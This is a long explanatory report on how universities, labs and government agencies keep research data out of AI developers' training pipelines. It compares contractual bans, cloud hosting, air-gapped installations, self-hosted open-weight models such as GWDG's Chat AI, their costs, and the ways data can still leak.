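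No dataset would show what employees had learned from failed sessions, but litigants can also obtain internal messages. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defence* reports that the publishers obtained private remarks in which OpenAI's head of ChatGPT called its products "largely substitutive" for journalism. Similar messages, which an ordinary audit would probably not include, could show that a team had planned a model's training around one customer's failures.

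A search is also better at proving a breach than at ruling one out. When the publishers found an article, they had evidence that OpenAI had copied it. But if an inspector didn't find the biologist's script, the developer might still have kept it in another dataset, or rewritten it so that the search missed it.

A university or a large toolmaker could avoid some of these problems by negotiating a right of inspection before it shares any data. The contract could name a neutral inspector, cover every stage of training, and require the developer to keep the datasets for a fixed period and supply its own search tools. It should also let the customer search without revealing the text. The publishers could load their articles onto OpenAI's machines because they had already published them, but the biologist would have to hand over the script she wanted to protect. She could instead supply *hashes*,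 short codes computed from each run of words, and the inspector could compare them with codes computed from the training data. This would find exact copies but miss any run in which a word had been changed.

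## Separate environments: commercial clouds and US national laboratories

An inspector can find data in a training set only after the developer has had the chance to use it. A *data silo*, an environment closed off by access rules or hardware, should keep usage data from reaching the developer's training systems. Some developers rely on *logical separation*, holding the data but using their own software to keep it out of training. Customers can also use the model through a cloud company, which runs it on servers the developer can't enter. A few customers install the model on machines with no connection to the developer.

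### Logical separation at OpenAI

OpenAI gives an unusually specific account of its internal separation in an app listing, Slack's *ChatGPT Agents*. Its "organizational sharding" labels each organisation's data, stored on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with that organisation's ID. Software working for one customer should retrieve only that customer's data. This protects the biologist's university from other customers, but it wouldn't by itself stop OpenAI from training on everyone's data. To prevent that, OpenAI relies on separate data pipelines, which it says are "designed to ensure that customer data cannot leak into training datasets".

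OpenAI also runs "custom-built internal services" that monitor where customer data go and help keep business customers' data out of its logs and data warehouses. Suppose an OpenAI programmer hunting for a bug adds code that records the full text of failed requests. The biologist's script would end up in an engineering log, and another team might copy that log into a central store for analysis. By then the script could have lost the ID that marked it as off limits, and someone assembling a training set could include it without knowing. If the monitoring works, it flags the script in the log, and OpenAI's privacy team removes it. A similar accident put Cursor's own code into the training data for Grok 4.5.

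OpenAI doesn't say in the listing how often the monitoring finds something, or what it would do if a model had already trained on the data. Customers can't test any of this either. The separation consists of rules in OpenAI's software, so an engineer with the right permissions could change them, and a manager could tell the engineer to. OpenAI says it backs the rules with "technical guardrails, internal policy, and annual training". Staff training should reduce careless mistakes, but it would do little against a deliberate decision by the company.

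Logical separation doesn't keep metadata from the developer either. *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a report by The Information, describes the contracts of C Spire, an American telecoms company. The contracts bar OpenAI and Anthropic from training on C Spire's data but let both collect technical usage data. C Spire believes this includes which applications are connected to the models. OpenAI says it uses such data only "to better understand how our services are used", and Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises the data. C Spire thinks neither company has explained clearly what it collects.

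### Amazon and Microsoft as hosts

Amazon Bedrock lets Amazon's cloud customers use models from several developers. According to Amazon's 2025 documentation, a developer delivers its model to Amazon, which copies it into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. The developer can't access these accounts, so it can't see the logs or the customers' prompts. If the biologist sends her script to Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's servers run the model and return the answer, and Anthropic receives nothing she wrote. Amazon also said that by default Bedrock didn't store prompts or outputs, train on them or pass them to the developers.

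Microsoft made similar promises in its documentation for the OpenAI models it runs in Azure. It said that OpenAI couldn't see customers' prompts and outputs, and that nobody would train foundation models on them without the customer's permission. Microsoft could store prompts that its abuse checks flagged, and its staff could read them, unless it had approved the customer for an exemption. According to Tom's Hardware, Microsoft has been offering customers who worry about OpenAI and Anthropic isolated environments that send no data to outside AI companies. The high cost may put many of them off.

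With cloud hosting, the customer has to trust the cloud provider instead of the model's developer. Anthropic could train on the biologist's script only if Amazon handed it over, which would breach Amazon's own promises and endanger a cloud business worth far more to it than the script. This makes a secret breach less likely. However, Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, as Microsoft is in OpenAI, and both hosts also develop general models of their own.

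A customer can't always tell from the seller's name who runs the servers. When Claude first appeared on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, in late 2025, it ran on Anthropic's own systems, and Microsoft handled access and billing. Amazon sells both Bedrock and a separate product called Claude Platform on AWS. Help Net Security's account of the monitoring system Anthropic launched in November 2026 lists Bedrock, but not Claude Platform on AWS, as a service where the cloud company operates the safeguards. A lab that chose the wrong one of two similar products might have no separation from Anthropic.

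### How the retention rule crossed into the clouds

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule of June 2026 showed that a developer can change how data is handled inside a cloud environment it can't access. Anthropic writes that its rules for covered models "follow the model", and it applies them on Bedrock, Google's cloud and Foundry as well as on its own platform. It didn't need access to Amazon's accounts to impose the rule, because it could decline to supply Fable 5 on other terms. The contract between the cloud company and the developer therefore matters as much as the access controls, and the cloud company's customers usually don't see it.

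The rule can also affect people who never use the new models. Anthropic says that zero data retention isn't available in an Azure subscription "where Covered Models can be accessed". This appears to mean that if an administrator makes Fable available to one team, everyone else in the subscription loses zero retention for their Claude requests. A university could avoid this by giving sensitive projects their own subscription.

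Tom's Hardware reports that a large US utility cancelled a planned test of Fable because Anthropic wouldn't agree to irrevocable zero data retention. Nvidia limited Fable to tasks that didn't involve sensitive data.

In November, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards restored separation for some of the clouds, because Amazon and Google run the misuse scanner themselves for Bedrock and Google's managed service. Help Net Security reports that, according to Anthropic, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy of the data once it has moved to customer-controlled storage. Support for Foundry was still "coming soon", so for a time data handling for the same model depended on where a lab bought it. Labs on Foundry had to rely on temporary zero retention, if they qualified, or accept the 30-day rule.

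### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico designs and maintains American nuclear weapons. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. Joshua Keating, who visited in January 2026, reports in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that OpenAI's representatives arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the parameters of a model called o3.

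The guards were there to protect OpenAI's property. Anyone who copied the parameters could run the model without paying, so a developer that installs a closed model on a customer's machines has to trust the customer with its most valuable asset. That is probably one reason why the biologist's university can't buy the same arrangement. (It could install an open-weight model, whose parameters are already public.)

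Venado was at first open to a wide range of science. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reports that it then moved Venado to a classified network, where its scientists share it with those from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Their work on it includes studying how plutonium ages. Vox reports that the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. In that sense the installation is *air-gapped*, so OpenAI can't collect prompts from it over a network.

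A model's parameters change only when someone runs a training process, so o3 on Venado can answer thousands of questions about plutonium without changing OpenAI's other models. Those questions could improve a later general model only if someone took them out of the laboratory and used them for training.

How well this works in practice depends on who controls the hardware, the logs and the updates. Control of the hardware is clearest, since Venado belongs to a government laboratory. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Neither the laboratory's announcement nor Keating's article explains who keeps the logs of scientists' sessions. The logs presumably stay on the classified network, because removing classified material without authority is a crime, but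 it is unclear whether OpenAI employees with security clearances may read them there.

It is also unclear how the model is updated. A new version would probably have to be delivered by hand again, and whoever installs or repairs the model could need access to the system around it. An engineer sent to find out why o3 kept failing on a kind of calculation would return to OpenAI knowing about the failure, even without taking any files. Such knowledge is the fourth training channel, and the laboratory's scientists could also supply it by telling OpenAI what the model does badly. Los Alamos says it has worked with OpenAI before to assess the reasoning of OpenAI's models.

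Later publications have mostly concerned hardware. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (July 2026) reported that the first processor server for its next two machines, Mission and Vision, was arriving for a test installation. Mission will run "exclusively in the classified space" from 2027, according to the laboratory. Neither the laboratory nor OpenAI appears to have announced a newer OpenAI model on Venado. If there hasn't been one, the scientists are still using a model that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025.

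This kind of separation has drawbacks besides old models. Vox reports that moving Venado to the secure network cut off a number of projects for researchers who had been using it for unclassified work. Even so, Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Keating he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent" on the model.

### What each silo stops

| Silo | What it keeps from the developer | What can still reach the developer | Who could bypass it |
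|---|---|---|---|
| Logical separation | Nothing; it keeps text out of training pipelines | Text, for purposes other than training; metadata | The developer's engineers and managers |
| Cloud hosting | Prompts and outputs, unless the terms say otherwise | Sales figures, safety alerts, reports from customers | The cloud company's staff; a customer's administrator who changes a setting |
| Physical separation | Anything sent over a network | What people remember, report or carry out | Laboratory staff; developer staff with access to the site |

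The silos differ most in how many people a breach would require and how likely someone outside the developer would be to notice it. At OpenAI, a few employees could redirect a data pipeline, and only their colleagues would be able to find out. Moving text from Bedrock to Anthropic would require people at both Amazon and Anthropic, and Amazon's records could reveal the transfer. At Los Alamos, someone would have to risk prison to copy classified files and get them past a security service that looks for such leaks.

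Physical separation is also the easiest of these arrangements to verify, at least for the laboratory. It owns the machines, so its staff can check that there is no outside connection and see who has copied what. The public can't check any of this. Its main evidence that the data stays inside is that a nuclear weapons laboratory has strong reasons of its own to keep it there.

None of these environments prevents a customer from sharing its data. A university can opt in to sharing with OpenAI, and Los Alamos could declassify a set of prompts and send them to the company. US agencies are supposed to specify in their contracts who may permit such sharing.

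### The federal ban on training

In April 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, told federal agencies to include a training ban in their contracts for AI. His memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), says contracts must "permanently prohibit" vendors from using the non-public data an agency enters, or the answers it gets back, to train "publicly or commercially available" AI without the agency's "explicit" consent. Vendors may also collect and keep agency information only when reasonably necessary for the purposes of the contract.

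"Permanently" is stronger than anything in the commercial terms that OpenAI and Anthropic offer other customers. The ban should survive both the end of the contract and later changes to the vendor's standard terms. It is otherwise narrow. It covers training but not the study of failed sessions or metadata. A developer could also argue that a reward model used only in-house isn't "publicly or commercially available", even though its scores would shape a model that is.

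M-25-22 doesn't apply to AI that an agency acquires "to carry out basic, applied, or experimental research", unless the research is meant to develop particular AI applications within the agency. If the biologist worked at a federal institute that bought an assistant for her experiments, the memorandum wouldn't require a training ban in the contract, though the institute could still ask for one. The memorandum also excludes intelligence agencies, AI in national security systems, common products with some AI built in, such as word processors, and AI that a contractor happens to use while doing other work. Venado's classified work almost certainly falls under the national security exception, so Los Alamos has to rely on its own contract and on secrecy law.

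Where the ban does apply, the agency can lift it by consenting. The employee who wrote the prompts doesn't have to agree, and Vought doesn't name an official who must decide or require anyone to tell staff that the agency has consented.

The agencies' contracts must also let them regularly monitor an AI system's performance, risks and effectiveness, for instance every quarter, using test data that the vendor can't see. A vendor that had the test data could train its model to pass. These tests measure how well a system works, so they wouldn't reveal whether the vendor had trained a different model on the agency's prompts. M-25-22 doesn't give agencies a right to search training data.

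The memorandum covers contracts that result from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, as the National Law Review notes, and older contracts only if an agency later exercises an option to extend them. It instructs agencies rather than companies, and JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* argues that the government must change its procurement regulations before such directives bind contractors. A future budget director could also rescind M-25-22, as Vought did with the previous administration's memorandum on buying AI, but bans in contracts already signed would remain in force.

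### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy through, has tried to turn the policy into standard contract language. Its March 2026 draft went well beyond M-25-22. According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, the draft would bar contractors and their service providers from using government data to train or improve AI models or to "inform business decisions", and from keeping the data beyond the scope of the contract. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* adds that these prohibitions would apply whatever the AI platform's own policies allowed.

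The words about business decisions are unusual. If a developer read an agency's failed sessions and then decided which skills to give its next model, it would arguably be using government data to inform a business decision. The clause could close the fourth training channel, and possibly the metadata channel if usage records count as government data. Proving a breach would be very hard, since a company can almost always give another reason for a decision.

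After contractors objected to the draft, GSA published a revision on 17 June. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the revised requirements must pass down the whole supply chain, to developers, operators, integrators and service providers that may have no contract with the government. This would help with a problem that users of tools like Elicit face: the company that trains the model has made its promise only to the toolmaker.

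The revision also eased other terms for contractors. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists an exemption for trade secrets from the duty to provide documentation, and a requirement that the government give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending the contract for cause. Both are normal business protections, but they suit a training ban poorly. A developer may regard the contents of its training data as a trade secret, and an agency would need to see those records. A contractor that has trained a model on the wrong data also can't easily fix the problem without retraining the model.

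The clause was still a proposal when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins reviewed it in July in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of government suppliers, submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) on 3 August. GSA could have changed the wording after that.

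### Data terms in the Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission has almost the opposite goal. It combines the national laboratories' data and supercomputers with companies' AI in the hope of doubling American research productivity within a decade. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*. Research teams that win Genesis funding sign separate contracts. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) contain the templates, which the teams can negotiate.

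Under the data use template, a team may use only cloud services that its members have approved in advance and that have "controls preventing training/retention by the service provider". Nobody may upload protected or sensitive data to a generative AI service unless the data's owner has approved it and the service's settings prohibit training on the data. The template also suggests attaching a list of approved tools with their "retention/training settings". Any research group could make a similar list, so that its members at least know which account to use.

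Different terms apply to an AI developer that joins the project as a partner rather than only selling it a service. The template classes prompts, outputs and metadata created or used in the project as "AI artifacts". Partners license one another to use these artifacts for the project and for "internal, non-commercial R&D", which seems to rule out training a commercial model. The template also offers a choice of two further licences. The first lets the partner use the artifacts to deploy the project's own models in the United States. The second gives that right to the laboratory's operator, while the partner keeps a permanent licence to "use, reproduce, modify" non-public project data, with no stated limit on purpose.

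The template calls this second licence "limited" because the partner may distribute the data only to its support contractors. But on a literal reading, a frontier developer with this licence could train a general model on the biologist's prompts. It is unclear from the template whether selling access to that model would count as distributing her data. A laboratory that wants to prevent such training should add an explicit ban, because the deployment licences override any marking of the prompts as protected.

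Protection also expires, after five years under the template. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract*, which covers a physics laboratory near Chicago, likewise allows up to five years unless the Department of Energy authorises something else. Other Genesis projects use an "open" version of the agreement, in which the partners intend to publish the data they generate under an open-source licence. Once the data is published, any developer can train on it, subject only to the licence. The department sees this as a benefit and tells teams in its guidance that publishing reusable data helps by "growing the corpus of scientific data ready for AI-training".

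Genesis contracts give the department's agreements officer, its Inspector General and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, "unrestricted access" to a funded organisation's records if they are pertinent to the research. Partners must also record where their training and evaluation data came from, and keep training logs good enough to reproduce the results. These rights are much stronger than those a commercial customer gets from OpenAI or Anthropic. However, the funded organisation must keep its records for only three years after the final report, and a developer could argue that training its next general model isn't pertinent to the project. If the developer only supplied a service, the auditors could read the team's contract with it and check which settings the team chose, but they would have no clear right to search the developer's own training data.

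The agreements also cover some changes of ownership. Neither side may transfer the funding agreement without the other's written consent, whereas Anthropic's commercial terms let Anthropic transfer a contract to a buyer of its business. But when one company buys another's shares, the contract often stays with the company that signed it, so there may be no transfer to approve. The template requires a funded company to report a change of control that would put it under the direction of a country such as China or Russia. It has no similar rule for a sale to an American AI developer, such as Cursor's sale to SpaceX.

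## Open-weight models on an institution's own machines

A university can't buy the arrangement that Los Alamos has for o3, but it can run an open-weight model *on-premises* (on machines it controls) without asking the developer. The developer doesn't receive the prompts or outputs, or learn how often people use the model. But the university has to supply the hardware and staff, and it can choose only from models whose weights developers have released.

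More companies became interested in running open-weight models on their own machines after Anthropic announced its 30-day retention rule. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that security experts worry about AI developers learning from customers' work without training on it directly. A month after Anthropic's announcement, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned businesses that they pay for AI twice, with money and with the knowledge they reveal to it. Microsoft sells an alternative, so the warning also served its own interests. Universities have less money to spend on the problem, but some have built their own services.

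### How Chat AI handles a request

GWDG, the joint computing centre of the University of Göttingen and the Max Planck Society, runs Chat AI for universities and research institutes across Germany. University supercomputers have the *accelerators* (the chips, usually GPUs, that run large models), but they run jobs from a queue and block most outside connections, while chatbot users expect an answer at once. *Chat AI* (Doosthosseini, Decker and colleagues, 2024) describes how GWDG worked around this problem without replacing the supercomputer's scheduling software.

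Suppose the biologist logs in to Chat AI with her university account, selects one of GWDG's own models and pastes in her script. Her browser sends the script and the rest of the conversation to a web server, where a gateway checks her access and picks the route for that model. Another program passes the request to the supercomputer over an encrypted connection. The key to this connection permits only one command, a script that forwards requests to a machine with the model already loaded. The model runs there in vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, and the answer returns to her browser. A scheduling script keeps submitting jobs so that the models stay loaded, and it starts extra copies when demand rises. In the 2024 tests, all this added about 23 milliseconds to a request.

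The web server is exposed to the internet, so GWDG restricted the key to stop a hacker who broke into the server from using it to explore the supercomputer. The hacker could still read messages passing through the server, because in 2024 Chat AI didn't encrypt them there. But he couldn't steal earlier conversations, because GWDG doesn't store any and the biologist's chat history exists only in her browser.

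GWDG records the date, user ID and length of each request and answer for billing, and keeps these records for a year, according to its *Data Privacy Notice*. It also records which model was requested and promises that nobody trains on conversations, according to its *Chat AI FAQ*. GWDG therefore has metadata about the biologist's session but no text to train on or study. The model's developer gets neither the text nor the metadata. All five training channels are closed to the developer as long as she uses a model at GWDG and leaves outside tools switched off.

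Chat AI opened on 22 February 2024 and had 9,000 users by June, with 400 to 500 of them active on a typical working day. In *Souveräne KI-(Grund)versorgung in Deutschland*, a talk by one of Chat AI's creators, Kunkel (2025) reported more than 700,000 users of GWDG's AI services at over 400 institutions. He didn't explain how he had counted them, and the total may include people who have access to the services but rarely use them.

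By late November 2026, GWDG's *Available Models* listed eleven open-weight models on GWDG's own hardware. The largest was Qwen 3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 397 billion parameters.

### Commercial models in the same menu

Chat AI's menu also includes Claude and GPT models, which run on other companies' servers. If the biologist selects one, GWDG leaves out her account details but forwards her text unfiltered, including any names or unpublished results in the conversation. Microsoft, which supplies the OpenAI models, may store messages for up to 30 days to prevent abuse. GWDG's privacy notice includes the terms for Microsoft's service but has no equivalent passage on Anthropic, so a Claude user can't learn from it how long her text might be kept or by whom.

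GWDG warns users about this and recommends its own models for privacy. Cost may also push people towards them. GWDG subsidised the outside models for its members, but its *Introduction of usage restrictions for external AI models* (2026) announced limits for each organisation from 25 May. A researcher can still undo the separation by selecting an outside model from a list. A lab that doesn't want to rely on researchers to choose the right model could set up its own copy of the chat interface and connect it only to GWDG's models. *KI Services* (Safenreider, 2026) says institutions can set up their own copy.

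### Northrop Grumman's stricter version

The American aerospace company Northrop Grumman runs open models on its own air-gapped servers, according to Tom's Hardware. Because the servers have no internet connection, an employee can't send a request to a hosted model by mistake, but web search and other online tools don't work either. As at Los Alamos, staff have to bring in new models and updates by hand.

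Northrop Grumman doesn't need a model developer's permission or engineers to do this, and no developer can ask for a report on how its model performed. It hasn't published which models it uses or how well they work. Other companies described in the same article chose weaker measures. Nvidia uses an in-house system for its most sensitive tasks. The drug company Novo Nordisk still uses Claude for some work but forbids staff to give it proprietary data. That ban costs almost nothing, but it relies on every employee recognising what is proprietary.

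### How much hardware a large model needs

The main obstacle for most institutions is memory. Take a model with about 1.05 trillion parameters, roughly the size of Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If each parameter is stored in 4 bits, or half a byte, the parameters alone need

1.05 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 525 GB.

A server with eight accelerators of 141 GB each has 1,128 GB, which leaves 603 GB after the parameters are loaded. Much of this goes to the model's keys and values, which take up more space as conversations get longer and more people use the model at once. At 8 bits per parameter, which preserves more of the model's accuracy, the parameters would take 1,050 GB and leave only 78 GB for all users' conversations.

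NHR@FAU (2026), the computing centre at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, ran Kimi K2.6 on eight cheaper accelerators whose memory could barely hold the model's parameters. One user complained that sessions stalled in a queue. The centre attributed at least part of the problem to the lack of space for keys and values and to the cards' slower memory. When another user asked for GLM 5.2, which he considered the best open model at the time, the centre replied that it would need sixteen Nvidia H100 accelerators.

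Developers have made large models cheaper to run by having them use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. Qwen 3.5, for example, uses 17 billion of its 397 billion. This reduces computation but doesn't save much memory, because the server has to keep all the parameters ready in case the next token uses a different 17 billion.

A single lab can manage with less hardware. NHR@FAU notes that DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the most popular models on its service, fits on two of Nvidia's small desktop machines. These machines would be much too slow for the whole university, but they might suit a biologist and three colleagues.

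### What it costs

NHR@FAU's service handles more than two billion tokens on a busy day. One user accounted for almost five billion in four weeks, over 15% of the total, so the whole service handled fewer than about 33 billion in that time. At that rate, it would handle at most about 433 billion a year.

NHR@FAU also quotes prices for buying tokens elsewhere. OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for its high-end models. Commercial hosts charged an average of $0.10 and $0.40 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Depending on the mix of input and output, 433 billion tokens would cost between $2.2 million and $6.5 million at the high-end prices, and between $43,000 and $173,000 at the prices for gpt-oss-120b.

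Suppose a server with eight large accelerators costs a lab $120,000 a year, including the purchase price spread over its lifetime, electricity and part of a technician's salary. (A lab can substitute its own figure.) At $5 per million tokens, the server breaks even if it processes 24 billion tokens a year, or about 66 million a day. The Erlangen user who used five billion tokens in four weeks averaged nearly 180 million a day, so one such user could justify the server. At $0.10 per million, the server would have to process 3.3 billion tokens a day to break even, more than the whole Erlangen service handles on a busy day.

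Running a model locally can therefore be cheaper than buying from a frontier developer if the lab keeps its server busy, but it is unlikely to be cheaper than renting an open model from a company that fills its machines with many customers' requests. A lab that rents has to trust the hosting company, as Bedrock's customers trust Amazon, though it can choose a host that doesn't train models. The comparison with OpenAI also overstates the local server's advantage, because OpenAI's price is for a stronger model.

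Kunkel estimated the cost of a basic service for all 3.6 million students and staff at German universities. For every 50,000 people, he assumed four small models running on one accelerator each and two larger models, of around 80 billion parameters, running on eight accelerators each. The national total would be 1,440 accelerators. Including electricity and eight support staff, he estimated the cost at €4.8 million a year, or about €1.33 per person.

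This estimate is probably optimistic. Kunkel's hardware budget works out at €12,500 per accelerator, which looks low for data-centre equipment. He assumed ten short requests per person a day, whereas a coding agent can send hundreds in an hour. He also excluded what researchers need for research itself, which he called a different workload. But even if the true figure were five times higher, it would be under €7 a person, so price alone doesn't explain why so few universities offer such a service. Kunkel thought basic AI provision was affordable but that nobody had agreed to fund it.

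### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A four-month lag would be a small drawback in return for keeping research data private, but an institution's users are usually further behind because the institution also has to find room for each new model on its machines.

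In February 2026, GWDG put off adding GLM-5 because it was slower than GLM-4.7, which was already popular, and needed twice the resources (*AI Community Meeting*, 2026). By late November, GWDG's newest large model dated from July. If that model matched the best open-weight models when it was released, and those were still four months behind closed models, GWDG's users had a model roughly as capable as the closed models of that March. The delay could be longer, since GWDG tends to run the smaller versions of new models.

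Smaller versions have improved, though. GWDG says GLM 5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, outperforms GLM 5.2 and approaches Claude Opus 4.8 on coding and agent benchmarks. GWDG gives no scores, and by then Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model.

Researchers can learn little from benchmarks about whether a local model is good enough for a particular piece of research. The accounts NHR@FAU collected from its heavy users are more informative, although the centre published them while looking for funding and had a strong incentive to choose favourable ones. A materials science group used the service to extract synthesis methods from tens of thousands of papers, work it expected to take years by hand. Another group used it to find and flag patients' details in medical records. One user built demonstration programs of over 100,000 lines of code. But the user who consumed almost five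 billion tokens eventually went back to commercial agents "because they are simply better".

These accounts suggest that local models already suit large, repetitive jobs such as reading papers and sorting records, where a researcher can check a sample of the results. The gap between local and frontier models probably matters more for long tasks in which an agent has to plan and recover from its own mistakes. Some researchers don't have the option of using a frontier model. The medical group said local hosting made its work possible, because it couldn't have sent the records to an outside company.

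### What can still leak

Running the model locally doesn't keep everything local. Chat AI's tools and partner institutions give the biologist's text several ways to leave GWDG.

| What she uses | Who receives her text | What they may keep |
|---|---|---|
| A model at GWDG | GWDG | No text; date, user ID and lengths for a year |
| A model at Leibniz University Hannover | GWDG and the university | No text |
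| A model at another research partner | GWDG and the partner | Depends on the partner's contract with GWDG |
| An OpenAI model | GWDG and Microsoft | Text, for up to 30 days, to prevent abuse |
| Web search | A search engine, which gets a query based on her chat | The query |
| A connected tool server | Whoever runs the server | Anything the model sends |

Web search is the easiest risk to overlook. GWDG's *Chat AI* explains that the tool uses the entire chat history to write a short search query. If the biologist has spent an hour discussing an unpublished link between a gene and a drug, the query may contain both names. A search company that also develops AI would receive less than her whole conversation, but perhaps the part she most wanted to keep secret. GWDG makes users switch on web search separately for this reason.

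Users can also connect Chat AI to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to exchange data with other software. GWDG's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* warns that any data from the chat may be sent to the server the user entered. The model's output determines what is sent, so the biologist may not know what that was until afterwards.

Serving software can leak metadata if it reports usage statistics to its makers. An administrator can usually turn this off, but blocking outgoing connections from the machines that run the models is safer. Supercomputing centres often already do this for security.

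A slow local service may cause more leaks than any of these tools. Some requests to NHR@FAU's overloaded service took up to 45 minutes, and according to NHR@FAU's *Request LLM API key & documentation*, technical problems disrupted it for several days in September. A researcher with a deadline will paste her script into her personal ChatGPT account, where training is on by default, rather than wait. A university that wants researchers to use its private service has to make it fast enough.

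Data can also reach developers when researchers publish their work. A German language-processing group uses NHR@FAU's models to generate German text for training other language models. If it publishes the text, any frontier developer can train on it too. Developers could also train on the biologist's corrected transcripts if she posts them alongside a paper. If she fine-tunes an open model on her corrections and releases it, a developer could prompt that model and train on its answers. Local hosting lets her decide what to release and when, but it can't limit what others do with the released material.

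### Checking the separation

A university that owns the machines can test them in ways that customers of OpenAI or Anthropic can't test those companies' servers. The simplest test is to disconnect the server from outside networks and see whether the assistant still works. Administrators can also record all outgoing traffic for a week, or put a canary (a unique string) in a prompt and search the traffic for it. Encryption could hide the canary, so blocking all traffic except to approved destinations is a stronger safeguard than searching. A file of parameters can't send data by itself, but the software that runs it can, and so can the model if someone gives it tools with internet access.

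Unlike the administrators, the biologist can't inspect GWDG's servers if she works in Munich and uses Chat AI in Göttingen. She can read the source code GWDG publishes, but she can't confirm that the servers run it unaltered. GWDG's AI services are certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, so an outside auditor has examined its procedures, but this doesn't prove that nobody ever stored a prompt. An administrator could also start recording conversations after the audit, and users would have no immediate way of noticing.

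She still has to trust an organisation, but it is a different kind. GWDG is owned by a university and a research society, and doesn't depend on selling general models for its income. It would gain little from secretly collecting scripts, and would lose the confidence of the institutions that pay for it. For projects with stricter requirements, GWDG has developed a way to run models on isolated hardware.

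### How long a downloaded model lasts

A developer can't recall a model that a university has downloaded. More than two years after Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, GWDG still offered it and recommended the small version as its standard choice for general conversation. The commercial models on GWDG's menu have been less permanent. In February, it told users that two versions of GPT-4o would be retired the following month. A new owner, a court order against Meta or a change in Meta's privacy policy wouldn't affect GWDG's copy of Llama or make it start sending prompts to Meta.

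The copy does become outdated, however. GWDG removed eight models and added eight others around the time of that February meeting. To keep up, it needs developers to release their next models on acceptable terms, which they have no obligation to do. Six of the eleven open-weight models on its November list came from Alibaba. If Alibaba stopped releasing its best models or adopted a new licence that barred universities from using them, GWDG could keep running the old ones, but its users would fall further behind over time.

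Institutions may lose the funding to run these models. The federal project that funds much of GWDG's AI work has €23 million and ends in December 2027. GWDG has begun turning the service from a research project into a permanent offering, and Kunkel proposed an association of institutions to govern the software and prevent a buyout. NHR@FAU had no dedicated funding. It borrowed accelerators from other research groups and from its director's budget, and its grants didn't allow it to reserve its other machines permanently for language models. In June it withdrew several of its largest models, including MiniMax M3. One researcher had just described using a version of MiniMax M3 to screen publications for a literature review and said he was "heavily dependent" on continued access.

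An institution can partly protect itself by saving the parameters, serving software and settings of any model it uses for a long project. It could then run the model elsewhere or at a later date, even if the central service dropped it. Other researchers could also repeat the work, which they often can't do after a company retires a hosted model.

### Does using open models spread general AI?

Someone who wants AI to speed up research without hastening more capable general models may object to open-weight models because they are general models themselves. Anyone can download them, including people who would misuse them, and nobody can withdraw them later. Universities that adopt them give developers a reason to release more. Universities also write software that makes the models cheaper to run, and they publish comparisons that show every developer where its models fail, which reopens the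 fourth training channel in public.

One lab's download of an open-weight model changes almost nothing, because the model is already available to everyone. The lab doesn't pay the developer or send it any usage data. If the lab bought a frontier developer's service instead, its fees would help fund the next general model, even if a no-training clause worked perfectly. Using the open model therefore seems to contribute less to general AI, particularly if the lab keeps its transcripts and fine-tuned models to itself.

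The objection is stronger against a national programme. A service for 3.6 million people would create large and visible demand, and governments that had paid for the hardware would want a steady supply of new models for it. They might then press developers to release models that would be safer kept closed. A programme could reduce this pressure by planning around existing models and replacing them only when its users' work requires it. However, GWDG lets its users vote on which models to add, and people tend to want better models when asked.

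## Confidential computing: checking that the provider cannot read the data

A university that runs an open-weight model can test whether the assistant still works with the server disconnected from the internet, but its researchers have to do without the best closed models. *Confidential computing* can partly replace this test when the model runs on a provider's machines. The provider processes the data in hardware-isolated memory that the machine's operator should be unable to read, and the user's device checks which software is running there before it sends anything. Apple, Google and Meta already run AI services of this kind, according to the essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. OpenAI began testing one with a few business customers on 25 November 2026.

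### From the laptop to the enclave and back

Ordinary encryption protects the biologist's script on its way to the provider. The provider's server then decrypts it, because the model needs readable text. Cryptographers have methods for computing on text that stays encrypted. But according to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), an audit by the security company NCC Group, these methods can manage only simple tasks such as producing a digital signature. Running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

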